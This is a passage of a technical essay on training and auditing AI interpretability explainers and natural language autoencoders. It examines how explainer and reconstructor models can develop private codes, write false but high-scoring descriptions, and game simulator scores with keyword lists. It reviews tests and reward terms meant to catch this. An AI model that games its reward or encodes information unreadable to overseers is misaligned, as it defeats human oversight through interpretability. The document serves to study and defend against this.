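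## Testing whether people can read what the simulator reads

The tests for keyword lists, catch-all phrases and padding work only if the simulator interprets words roughly as a person would. A simulator trained on the explainer's own output may learn associations that no reader would make, and the score then rises while the description becomes less informative to people.

### How a simulator can hide the explainer's mistakes

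Transluce trained its simulator to predict a neuron's real activations from a description of the neuron and a text excerpt. The simulator therefore learns how neurons with such descriptions usually behave, even when that differs from what the descriptions say. If the explainer often makes the same mistake, the simulator learns to correct for it.

Suppose the explainer tends to write "formal legal language" for neurons that actually respond to semicolons, because legal texts contain so many of them. A text of 100 tokens has 10 semicolons, and the neuron activates on all of them. A person who trusts the description might mark 12 legal words and no semicolons, and so might a simulator without this training. The score is

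(0 × 78 − 12 × 10) / sqrt(12 × 10 × 90 × 88) = −120 / 975 ≈ −0.12

A simulator that has seen many such neurons during training marks 9 of the semicolons and one other token:

(9 × 89 − 1 × 1) / sqrt(10 × 10 × 90 × 90) = 800 / 900 ≈ 0.89

The description is equally wrong with both simulators. Writing "semicolons" instead could have raised the explainer's score by up to 1.12 with the first simulator but by only 0.11 with the second, so the second provides little incentive to correct the mistake.

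Selection can strengthen such a habit. Transluce's second-round simulator trained on the descriptions that the first-round simulator had ranked best. If the first simulator had learned to take "formal legal language" as a sign of semicolons, descriptions with that phrase would have ranked higher and appeared more often in the second simulator's training data. Choi and colleagues don't report a case of this, but they list the risk among their limitations, warning that fine-tuning can teach the simulator "uninterpretable patterns" and so raise the scores of descriptions that people find harder to interpret.

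Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, provides direct evidence for pairs of models that train together. Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known, and then trained an NLA on each model. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description placed her "at the market carrying a mirror", but its reconstruction still scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed one claim in the description at a time. Changing the false words "market" and "mirror" lowered the score by 0.10 and 0.11, while changing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words.

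All five standard runs developed private codes of this kind. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output, the score dropped by 0.17 to 0.38. The new reconstructor still relied on true claims but mostly ignored the coded ones, so the drop wasn't simply due to weaker reading overall. Each story had only five details, drawn from short word lists, which probably makes a code easier to form than in ordinary text.

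### Three kinds of simulator

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, advise using different models as explainer and simulator. If the same model fills both roles, the explainer can use a code or misunderstand a concept and still score well, because the simulator shares the misunderstanding. They also want the simulator to predict activations as a person would. Their simulator, for vision models, estimates the probability that an image contains a concept. They adjusted it to human labels by fitting only two numbers, which leaves almost no room for a code. However, their automatic explainer and simulator are both versions of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, so they could still share some mistakes.

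The 2023 OpenAI method doesn't follow this advice, since it used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. Transluce's pipeline does, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and a Llama model simulated them, but fine-tuning on the explainer's output could still have given the two models a shared vocabulary. Transluce's last explainer also shared a base model with the simulator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may account for some of that explainer's slightly higher score. The explainer and simulator should therefore have separate training data as well as being different models.

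The table compares the three main choices. The first two rows give average simulation scores for the same descriptions. The third gives FVE, which is on a different scale.

| Simulator | Accuracy | Cost | Exposure to private associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen and prompted | 0.38 (Llama-3.1-70B) | High: a large model and a long prompt | Cannot learn the explainer's habits |
| Fine-tuned on the explainer's output, then frozen | 0.61 (Llama-3.1-8B) | About 0.02 cents per description | Learns the habits present in its training data |
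| Trained jointly with the explainer | FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 (Gemma-3-27B) | 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs | New conventions can form at every step |

The 0.61 may overstate how well the fine-tuned simulator understands descriptions, because learned associations raise the score as real accuracy does. A frozen simulator that is too small to apply concepts reliably favours keyword lists, but Choi and colleagues found that a model large enough to work from a prompt alone was too slow for their purpose. A frozen simulator also has to expose the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 10, which most commercial models don't do.

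An explainer trained against a frozen simulator can still learn which wordings happen to produce good predictions, so freezing the simulator doesn't make it safe to optimise against. It does stop the simulator from adapting to the explainer's wording.

A sensible compromise is to fine-tune a small simulator on descriptions that the explainer didn't write. These could be correct descriptions of artificial features, where a short program supplies the activations. Choi and colleagues suggest training on the activations that people predict from a description. An NLA needs a trained reader because no off-the-shelf model turns text into another model's activations, so auditing it requires an independent reconstructor.

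### Rescoring with an outside simulator

The most direct check is to score the finished descriptions with a simulator that wasn't used in training. On Transluce's fine-tuned simulator, the explainer's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human expert's 0.55, and the explainer scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. Choi and colleagues then scored the same descriptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. The explainer averaged 0.38 and the human expert 0.34, and the explainer scored higher on 65 neurons. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

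The explainer still led on the prompted model, so associations that the first simulator picked up during fine-tuning can't explain the whole lead. The lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but all the scores were lower too. It was 11% of the expert's score on the fine-tuned simulator and 12% on the prompted one, so the smaller lead is not evidence of a code.

The check does not rule out other problems. Both simulators belong to the Llama 3.1 family and may make the same errors on the same words. Keyword lists would pass the check, as would catch-all descriptions if the excerpts contain no close negatives. The explainer's advantage from having more attempts also carries over to the second simulator.

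The human baseline is not fully independent of the simulator. Four experts wrote trial descriptions, and Transluce chose the one whose descriptions consistently scored higher. That expert, who was also one of the researchers, could then revise against the fine-tuned simulator's score. This makes the baseline harder for the explainer to beat, but it also means selection shaped the human descriptions as well as the explainer's. The expert may have learned to write for the simulator instead of for people. A better baseline for readability would come from someone who never sees a score.

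For a training run, one should compare gains on the two simulators, because their scores differ anyway. Suppose training raises the score from 0.50 to 0.62 on the training simulator and from 0.32 to 0.33 on an outside one. To estimate how large the outside gain should be, one can take artificial features and replace poor descriptions with correct ones. If this adds 0.12 on the training simulator and 0.08 on the outside one, then a real improvement that added 0.12 on the training simulator should also have added about 0.08 on the outside one. A gain of 0.01 would suggest that the explainer had mostly learned what suits the training simulator.

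### Rewriting the descriptions

Rewriting an NLA's descriptions takes much less compute than training an independent reconstructor, because the existing reconstructor can read the new text. If the explainer's exact wording carries hidden information, a rewrite that keeps the meaning should destroy that information and lower FVE.

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. They concluded there was little evidence of hidden coding.

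Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One made the text coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other summarised it in two or three sentences. The researchers argue that a loss is expected because both rewrites remove information. This is reasonable, but it also means that the reconstructor was probably getting information from contradictions. A person who reads that a character is called both Ellis and Scott has to discard at least one name, while the reconstructor can use both. The loss from these two rewrites may also have grown late in training.

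Dingeto tried a wider range of changes on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of the original reconstruction score that remained after each change.

| Change to the description | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Function words masked | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

The paraphrase and the synonyms would have badly damaged a code that depended on exact words. The reconstructor evidently relies on the general meaning of the content words and on their order, as any reader of English would.

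Some descriptions can fail the test even when the average result is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar test on a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, in which a model from outside the pair rewrote the text. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. But 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, even though a judge model had found their meaning unchanged. Evaluators should therefore check the worst cases as well as the average, and read the descriptions whose reconstructions moved most.

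The rewriting tests measure whether the information survives rewording, not whether the writing is good or the claims are true. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training, and that the NLAs made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

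Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three smaller open models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and found that the share of claims unsupported by the source rose as reconstruction improved, ending at 78% to 84%. In the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models, the share ranged from 76% to 93% and was highest for Qwen2.5-7B.

Even so, an outside reader could learn a good deal from these texts. Lek and colleagues gave the released NLAs' descriptions, without the source, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model not involved in training the NLAs. It picked the true continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time and answered classification questions, such as those about topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. Descriptions often quote the last few words of the input, which probably makes the right continuation easy to spot.

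A harder test compared each description with one written for a closely related text that had a different answer. If one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other says that Bob lent it to Alice, a description that mentions only the loan doesn't help tell them apart. After the warm start, the right description made the correct answer roughly 2 to 3 times as probable as the wrong description did. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, this ratio rose to between 3 and 11. The descriptions therefore became more informative to an outside reader, although more of their claims became false.

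### An NLA that started on false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers used Qwen2.5-7B to test how little truth reconstruction needs. They gave two NLAs different warm starts: Claude wrote the usual summaries for the control, and statements that were related to the text but false for the other. For example, when a text was about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning.

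The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judge whether each claim was true of its text, with generous partial credit. They call a true claim "plausible" because nobody can check whether it also describes the model's internal processing.

| | Control | Started on false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
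| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started on false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The control got worse too, losing nearly two thirds of its plausible claims while its FVE rose. By the end, 92.4% of its claims were implausible, very close to the 92.6% that Lek and colleagues measured for Anthropic's released Qwen NLA with a different judge.

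These were small NLAs on a fairly old model. The researchers report that claims by Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible much more often: 64% of those about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the small NLAs, even though its descriptions were truer.

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true words are enough, especially those about the last token. Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. For example, its description of the textile text correctly gave the final word as "wheat". The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns to decode them.

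Two results give good evidence that the last token matters. The NLA warm-started only on final paragraphs did nearly as well as the control, and *some observations about nla explanations* found that, on Gemma-3-12B, removing the final paragraph hurt reconstruction far more than removing the first two together. *nla thought anchors* reports a conflicting result, that the first sentence matters most, but it concerns activations taken as a model approaches an answer, where the last token may reveal less.

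The judge's method also fits this explanation. It scored whole claims, so a sentence that quoted the right token but misdescribed its role could count as false. In one example, both NLAs correctly quoted "exer", the cut-off word at the end of a text on exercise, but surrounded it with invented details. More than 0.7% of the words could therefore have been accurate, even though the judge rated only 0.7% of the claims plausible.

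The last token can't easily explain all of the FVE, though. Claude's false descriptions already quoted it before reinforcement learning began, when FVE was only 0.33. Training then added 0.35, while the share of plausible claims hardly changed. Either the explainer began to quote more of the input inside its false claims, or training gave those claims a meaning that both models used. The second is realistic, since it happened with Dingeto's pairs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a false claim hurt reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text.

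Both explanations are probably right to some extent, and simple edits to the descriptions could show how much each contributes. One edit is to delete every phrase copied from the input and rescore the descriptions. If FVE drops sharply, most of it came from the copied phrases. Another is to swap the false claims between two descriptions with the same last token. If FVE falls, those claims carried information that the last token did not.

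### Why false claims survive a paraphrase test

Paraphrasing a description exposes codes that depend on exact wording but not codes that depend on meaning, because a paraphrase keeps the description's claims whether or not they are true. Suppose a description says Mia is "at the market" when she is in a forest. Changing the phrase to "in a marketplace" keeps the error, and a reconstructor that has learned to treat markets as forests can still decode it. Translating the description into French would keep the error too.

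False claims also survive when there is no code, because one wrong detail barely affects the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares original descriptions with versions that contain one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The original gave the better reconstruction in only 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This test used 35 conversations and the standard error is 6.7 points, so the difference could be chance. The original gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with a description of another conversation.

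The geometry shows why. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. For angles this small, one can combine the two roughly as the sides of a right triangle:

sqrt(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

The error grows by 0.06 degrees, which is also the paper's average for one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. A paraphrase test counts a 1.78-degree increase as a small loss, so it would hardly detect a false claim.

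The effect on the reward is just as small. With the reward equal to −(2 − 2cos θ), going from 22 to 22.06 degrees lowers it by about 0.0008. The smallest length penalty syvb used, on a different Qwen model, was 0.001 per token. With that penalty, an explainer would lose reward by correcting a false claim if the correction took even one extra token.

Dingeto reached a similar result by altering 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably lowered the reconstruction score. The true share is probably higher, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found that other methods could barely recover many specific facts from the activation. An explainer that learned to write specific details during its warm start must invent them when it can't recover them, and the reward does little to discourage this.

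A successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues. A paraphrase test also shows that the information survives rewording. Checking whether the text's claims are true requires comparing them with the source text, and checking whether the reconstructor uses them requires altering them one at a time.

Edits meant to change a single claim need checking. In Dingeto's audit, one judge model changed exactly one claim in only 68% of its edits. Most of its other edits also rewrote neighbouring text, which made the reconstruction seem about seven times as dependent on specific claims as it was. A different judge made valid edits 99% of the time.

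## Adding safeguards to the reward and the starting point

Neither a high score nor a successful paraphrase shows that a description is true or readable, so a trainer has to get those qualities from outside the basic reward. Some can come from the text that the explainer learns to imitate before it is trained on the reward. Others need a penalty for drifting from that text, extra terms in the reward, or a different formula for turning errors into reward.

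### The warm start

The explainer in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) begins as a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of a token, which an ordinary language model has not been trained to handle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these copies produced nonsense. In some early runs without a warm start, reinforcement learning turned the output into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) kept rising. FVE did not reveal the problem because the reconstructor had evidently learned to recover activations from the garbled text.

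A similar loop can also fail outright. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) trains one network to translate mathematical certificates into English and a second to reconstruct them from the English. Without supervised examples, the first network writes unintelligible text and the second learns nothing useful from it. This failure is easy to notice because the score stays low.

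A warm start initially prevents both problems, but it also sets patterns that may last. For Anthropic's NLAs, Claude read each text and listed the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at its end. The researchers admit that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The prompt also invited quotations and required the last feature to describe the end of the text. The explanations' paragraph about the final token, which seems to contribute most to reconstruction, came from that requirement. That paragraph and the style of short paragraphs with bold headings both survived reinforcement learning.

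*Cycle consistent activation oracles* suggests that later training reinforces whatever the explainer does first, because the reconstructor learns to work from that kind of output, whether descriptions or guesses at the original text. The project's warm start included predicting the surrounding tokens, and the trained explainer mostly guessed at the surrounding text. This fits the suggestion, but the project did not compare different warm starts.

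A warm start does little to ensure that descriptions are true. In the experiment that began with false descriptions (*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner, 2026), the explainer's loss after the warm start was 1.43 on the false descriptions and 1.39 on ordinary ones, so it had learned to imitate both about equally well. A low loss at this stage is therefore almost no evidence of the examples' quality. The reconstructor's FVE was a better guide. It was much lower with the false descriptions until reinforcement learning closed most of the gap, so the time to check is before reinforcement learning begins.

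For an explainer of single features, the main danger is a warm start on examples that already contain the hacks. Transluce's database could supply examples, but its descriptions were chosen by simulation score, and the "ab" neuron shows that a bare list can score highest. Before training, a trainer can test the examples on unseen triggers and close negatives and drop those that fail. Correct lists should stay in, or the explainer will learn to invent concepts for features that have none.

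### Deriving the KL penalty

The warm start sets only where training begins. A KL penalty keeps pulling the explainer back towards a reference model, usually the explainer as it stood after the warm start. Write π₀(z) for the probability that the reference model gives to a description z, π(z) for the explainer's probability, and r(z) for the reward. With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

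J = Σ π(z) r(z) − β Σ π(z) log( π(z)/π₀(z) )

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the explainer favours text that the reference model finds unlikely. To find the best explainer, define

π*(z) = π₀(z) exp( r(z)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(z) and substituting it into J gives

J = β log Z − β Σ π(z) log( π(z)/π*(z) )

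Z doesn't depend on the explainer. The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best explainer is therefore π*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β).

For a keyword list L and a concept C, the constant cancels:

π*(L)/π*(C) = π₀(L)/π₀(C) × exp( (r(L) − r(C))/β )

In the river example, the list scores 0.1215 more than the concept. Suppose the reference model writes the concept 1,000 times as often as the list. The list becomes more common than the concept when exp(0.1215/β) exceeds 1,000, which requires β below 0.1215/ln 1,000, or about 0.018. The table gives the list's share of the two descriptions after training, for this reference model and two others.

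| β | Reference writes the concept 1,000 times as often | Reference writes both equally often | Reference writes the list 10 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.04 | 2% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.02 | 30% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In the last column, no value of β brings the list's share below its starting 91%. A very large β holds it there, and any smaller β raises it. The penalty can only preserve good behavior that the explainer already has from the warm start.

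Training could find the list even if the explainer rarely writes one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* samples eight descriptions for each of 256 activations at every step, or 2,048 in all. At that rate, an explainer that writes a list once in 1,000 tries would produce about two per step and about 1,000 over the 500 steps of a run.

The same paper sets β to 0.01, but the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Many training setups divide each reward by the standard deviation of its group. In a group of four lists and four concepts, the standard deviation is about 0.06, so the gap of 0.1215 becomes 2. The list then becomes more likely than the concept at any β below 2/ln 1,000, or 0.29, instead of 0.018. A trainer who copies a published β into code with a different scaling could easily end up with almost no penalty.

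### What the penalty preserves

The explainer can inherit the reference model's flaws because the reference model's probabilities carry over. Suppose the reference model ends 99% of descriptions with a useless sentence. If dropping the sentence leaves the reward unchanged, the best explainer still writes it 99% of the time. With β at 0.01 and no rescaling, dropping it would have to raise the reward by 0.01 × ln 99, or about 0.046, for half of the descriptions to lose it. Under a tight length cap, dropping the sentence can raise the reward that much by making room for more useful text, which is probably how training removed the Carthage sentence. Without a cap or a length penalty, the useless sentence might stay.

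*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related effect in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A larger KL coefficient helped the reasoning keep a non-trivial length during training. Preserving length was the goal there, but in an explainer with a wordy warm start, a larger KL coefficient would work against a length penalty.

False details can persist in the same way. Correcting a false claim in one released NLA's descriptions would raise the reward by only about 0.0008. With β at 0.01, that increase multiplies the odds of the correct version by exp(0.08), or 1.08. An explainer that gets a detail wrong 75% of the time after the warm start would still get it wrong about 73% of the time. In several NLA runs the share of false claims grew, so some false claims must have earned more reward than the true versions.

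The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* uses the original model, without the explainer's training, and shows it only the generated text. Nothing in this setup favors the warm start's style, so the penalty mainly tests fluency. It should do less to preserve the warm start's filler, but it also does less to keep the output in the form of a description, since a fluent guess at the original text would pass.

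*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that only the warm start and the penalty keep NLA text readable. If so, the text will stay readable only as long as they outweigh the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce text that only the reconstructor can decode, though they haven't seen this in their warm-started runs.

### Subtracting what the description gives away

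An explanation can also succeed by stating the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, addressed this for models that answer a question and explain their answer. A second model, the simulator, predicts the answer from the question and the explanation. If the explanation for choosing "garage" is "garage is the only place", the simulator succeeds without learning why. Hase and colleagues therefore rewarded the explainer with

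r = α·p(answer | input, description) − (1 − α)·p(answer | description)

The first probability comes from a simulator given both the question and the explanation, and the second from the same simulator with the question removed. To make both predictions reliable, the researchers randomly hid either the question or the explanation during the simulator's training.

Suppose an explanation that states the answer gives probabilities of 0.99 with the question and 0.99 without it. Another explanation helps only someone who has read the question, and gives 0.90 and 0.40. At α = 0.8, the informative explanation scores higher, with 0.64 against 0.59. At α = 0.9, the one that states the answer scores higher, with 0.79 against 0.77. The two score equally at about α = 0.87. Hase and colleagues chose α by the quality of the resulting explanations, using 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the dataset and the training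 method.

Training on this reward with a method that approximates gradients through the generated text had modest results. On multiple-choice questions that require common sense, the share of explanations that gave away the answer fell from 85.58% to 75.21% for one type of model. The researchers also measured how much explanations helped the simulator, giving equal weight to the group that gave away the answer and the group that didn't. Only one of four changes in this measure was statistically significant. Reinforcement learning on the same reward was unstable, and it lowered the measure from −1.31 to −9.15 points for the same type of model.

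Human explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time on the same questions and about 97% of the time on a second dataset. Hase and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in itself, and neither should anyone who adapts the method, because a good explanation often makes the answer obvious.

The formula doesn't transfer directly to feature descriptions. A feature's one description has to work on many texts, and the "answer" is the pattern of activations on a text that the explainer hasn't seen. Without that text, the simulator can't predict anything, so the subtracted term would be about the same for every description. Subtracting the score the simulator gets without the description wouldn't help training either, because that score is identical for all candidates on the same text and cancels when training compares them.

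A closer equivalent subtracts the score from plain string matching. A short program marks every token the description quotes, and its score replaces the second probability. In the river example, the program scores 0.88 with the eight-name list and 0 with "names of rivers", which quotes no trigger. At α = 0.8, the reward is 0.8 × 0.88 − 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.53 for the list and 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 for the concept. The concept gets the higher reward for any α below about 0.88.

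This version would lower the score of a correct list, such as the description of a feature that responds only to Tokyo, NYC and Paris. An explainer could also avoid the deduction by rewording the items in its list, for example by writing "the river through London" instead of "Thames". Scoring on unseen triggers avoids both problems, as long as it exempts features with no triggers outside the list.

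In an NLA, the answer that a description can give away is the input text, so the deduction would have to cover copied phrases. Alternatively, the trainer could give the reconstructor the last dozen tokens of the input along with every description, so that copying those tokens would earn nothing. This idea is untested, and it would change what FVE means, because the reconstructor already reaches an FVE of 0.64 from the last 12 tokens alone.

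### Rewarding facts that match the input

A more direct way to discourage false details is to check them. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, a July 2026 post, described an attempt to do this on Qwen 3.6-27B. Ordinary NLA training had raised FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but a judge model found about 90% of the specific claims unsupported by the input. When ten judge models compared descriptions from before and after reinforcement learning, they preferred the later ones 54.5% of the time, barely above chance.

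The post's author first tested which words the reconstructor relied on. One rewrite replaced names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind, so that Bing Maps became a payment service and Redmond became Austin. The other kept those details and changed the topic and style around them. Across 400 descriptions, swapping the details lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, and changing the topic and style lowered it by 0.072. On Anthropic's released checkpoints, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

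This seems to contradict Dingeto, who found that the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of specific claims. But Dingeto changed one claim at a time, while the swap changed every name, number and quotation at once. Quotations often include the final words of the input, which strongly affect the reconstruction, so changing them may account for much of the 0.219. Repeating the swap without changing the quotations would show how much depends on the names and numbers.

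The author then added a fact-matching term to the reward. A program extracts the names, numbers and similar details from a description, and the term is the share of them that also appear in the input text. If a description mentions Jake and 17, and only Jake appears in the input, the term is 0.5.

| Training steps with the new term | Share of details found in the input | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
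| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The judges preferred the descriptions from the new reward 83.6% of the time. FVE stayed level, so the false details had not been necessary for that level of reconstruction. But the result comes from a single model, and the post has no comparison run that continued for 800 steps without the new term, where FVE might have risen further.

The improvement in the matched share is also hard to interpret, because an explainer can raise the share by naming fewer details. A description with one correct detail out of eight scores 0.125. If the explainer keeps the correct detail and only one or two others, the share rises to about 0.4, though the description contains no new correct details. The post doesn't report how many details the descriptions contained. The stable FVE is some evidence that the explainer didn't delete most of them, since the swap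 test suggests that the reconstruction depends heavily on details.

Exact string matching itself rewards copying tokens. The surest way to raise the share is to quote the last few words of the input, which the reader can already see. The term also gives credit for a correct name in a false statement, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" when Alice was the lender.

A fact-matching term would count some true details as errors, including the most interesting ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about grabbing a carrot, the NLA's descriptions at the line break already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model was planning to rhyme with. If the program searches only the text before the activation, it won't find "rabbit". The term would therefore teach the explainer to leave out what the model has worked out for itself, even though finding this is often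 the reason for using an NLA.

### Using a judge to check claims

A judge model can allow for such cases. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.8 was given the input text, four continuations sampled from it, and the eight descriptions of one activation in shuffled order. It scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. A correct prediction about the continuation earned as much credit as a correct statement about the input, so such a judge could give credit for "rabbit". Claims it couldn't check didn't affect the score.

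When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A baseline NLA had described an announcement for a Korean language programme as a presentation by a student organisation at a named university, and got the university wrong. The supervised NLA described it as an academic event in a "likely university setting". The rubric gave almost no credit for empty statements, but it also called for heavy penalties for false claims. If a false detail loses twice as many points as a correct one gains, naming a detail raises the expected score only when the explainer is right more than two thirds of the time. Most NLA explainers are right far less often than that, so the penalty ended up rewarding catch-all descriptions.

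The researchers then trained for 500 ordinary steps and applied the judge only in the final 50, weighting its score so that it accounted for roughly half of the variation in the reward. Claims became substantially more accurate, while vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. Other evaluations didn't get meaningfully worse, except that the NLA became less likely to mention a concept the researchers had injected into the model. A short final phase seems to be the better starting point for anyone trying this, though 50 steps may have been too few for the hedging to develop.

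Dingeto's attempt shows why a new reward term needs an independent check. Dingeto rewarded an explainer for clauses that the reconstructor depended on. The rewarded measure rose, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The explainer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the measure counted. Changing the model under study worked better. Dingeto trained it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. With small models trained on text made from templates, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time. With Pythia-160M, which had already been trained on ordinary text, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the change. Because this method alters the model, it can't help someone who has to explain an existing model as it is.

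### Fluency terms

Earlier work on image captioning supports adding a term for fluency. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioning model with CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP was not trained to judge grammar, and the captions often repeated words. One caption of parked planes ends with "terminal window motion position area motionn". The captions still scored well in image search, where a model given one of them put the right image first 42.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% for captions from the model before this training.

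The researchers made a grammar score by taking captions that people had written and randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling their words. They trained a small classifier on top of CLIP's text encoder to tell the damaged captions from the originals, and used

reward = 2 × CLIP score + probability that the caption is grammatical

The new caption for the same image was "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". The search model's success rate fell to 35.8%, still well above 21.8%. The score on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, rose from 11.2 to 71.0. The search model was another version of CLIP, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from wording that was useful only to CLIP.

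An explainer could use the same kind of classifier, trained on damaged versions of good descriptions. The probability that an ordinary language model gives to the text is easier to obtain, but the total log-probability falls with every extra token, so it also penalises length. The average per token avoids this but favours predictable text, and repeated phrases are very predictable to a language model.

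A fluency term prevents garbled text and some of the decline in writing quality that NLAs show during training. It doesn't penalize a list of rivers, because "names such as the Nile, the Thames and the Danube" is grammatical, and it doesn't penalize broad categories or false claims either.

### A second score on the model's output

Descriptions that suit only one score may do badly on another that measures something different. For single features, the obvious second score to add to the reward is the output score from SAEExplainer's evaluation, which tests whether text generated with the feature amplified fits the description. That score fell when harder selection on activation produced narrower descriptions, so rewarding it should favor broader ones.

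Suppose a narrow description scores 0.90 on activation and 0.40 on output, and a better one scores 0.80 and 0.65. The narrow description ranks higher on activation alone, but the better one ranks higher in a weighted average once the output score has more than 29% of the weight. The extra computation is modest because the amplified text doesn't depend on the description, so a trainer can generate it once for each feature and use it to judge every candidate.

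The output score doesn't suit every feature. If a feature responds to one thing and promotes another, an accurate description of its triggers will score poorly. The score can also be near chance for a whole layer, as it was for one in Gemma-2-27B, so a trainer should first test known good descriptions on each layer and leave the score out of the reward where they fail. Judges that look for the literal words of the description would also reward keyword lists, so their instructions need to rule out literal word matching.

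An NLA allows a different test of effects on output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the line break in the couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with a mouse or house rhyme about half the time. In another case, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers. The model became more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. This second edit is stronger evidence because it didn't contain the words the model went on to write.

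Using the test as a reward would require many runs of the model for every description. The test also checks only the edited words. A description could include a correct "rabbit" and five invented details, and the edit would succeed just as well.

### Changing the shape of the reward

The formula that converts errors into reward can affect the writing even when FVE stays the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally took the logarithm of the reconstruction error, because one model had rare, enormous activations and the logarithm limited their influence. They later scaled all activations to length 1, which removed the problem. In informal experiments, dropping the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered results on one group of evaluations, but it substantially improved writing quality and coherence at the same FVE.

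They don't explain the improvement, but one possible explanation involves the KL penalty. With reward −log(error), a small reduction in error raises the reward by about that reduction divided by the current error. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.8, the error is 0.56 at an FVE of 0.3 and 0.24 at an FVE of 0.7. Lowering the error by 0.01 then raises the reward by about 0.018 at the lower FVE and 0.042 at the higher one. Without the logarithm, the increase is 0.01 at both. The logarithm therefore gives reconstruction more weight against a fixed penalty as training goes on, so the penalty does less to limit changes in the writing. This can't explain the improvement in setups that divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, because the division removes the difference in scale.

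Lek and colleagues made a larger change. They point out that squared error rewards only information that moves the average of the activations a description could refer to. For example, four equally likely activations might point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess and the reward stay the same.

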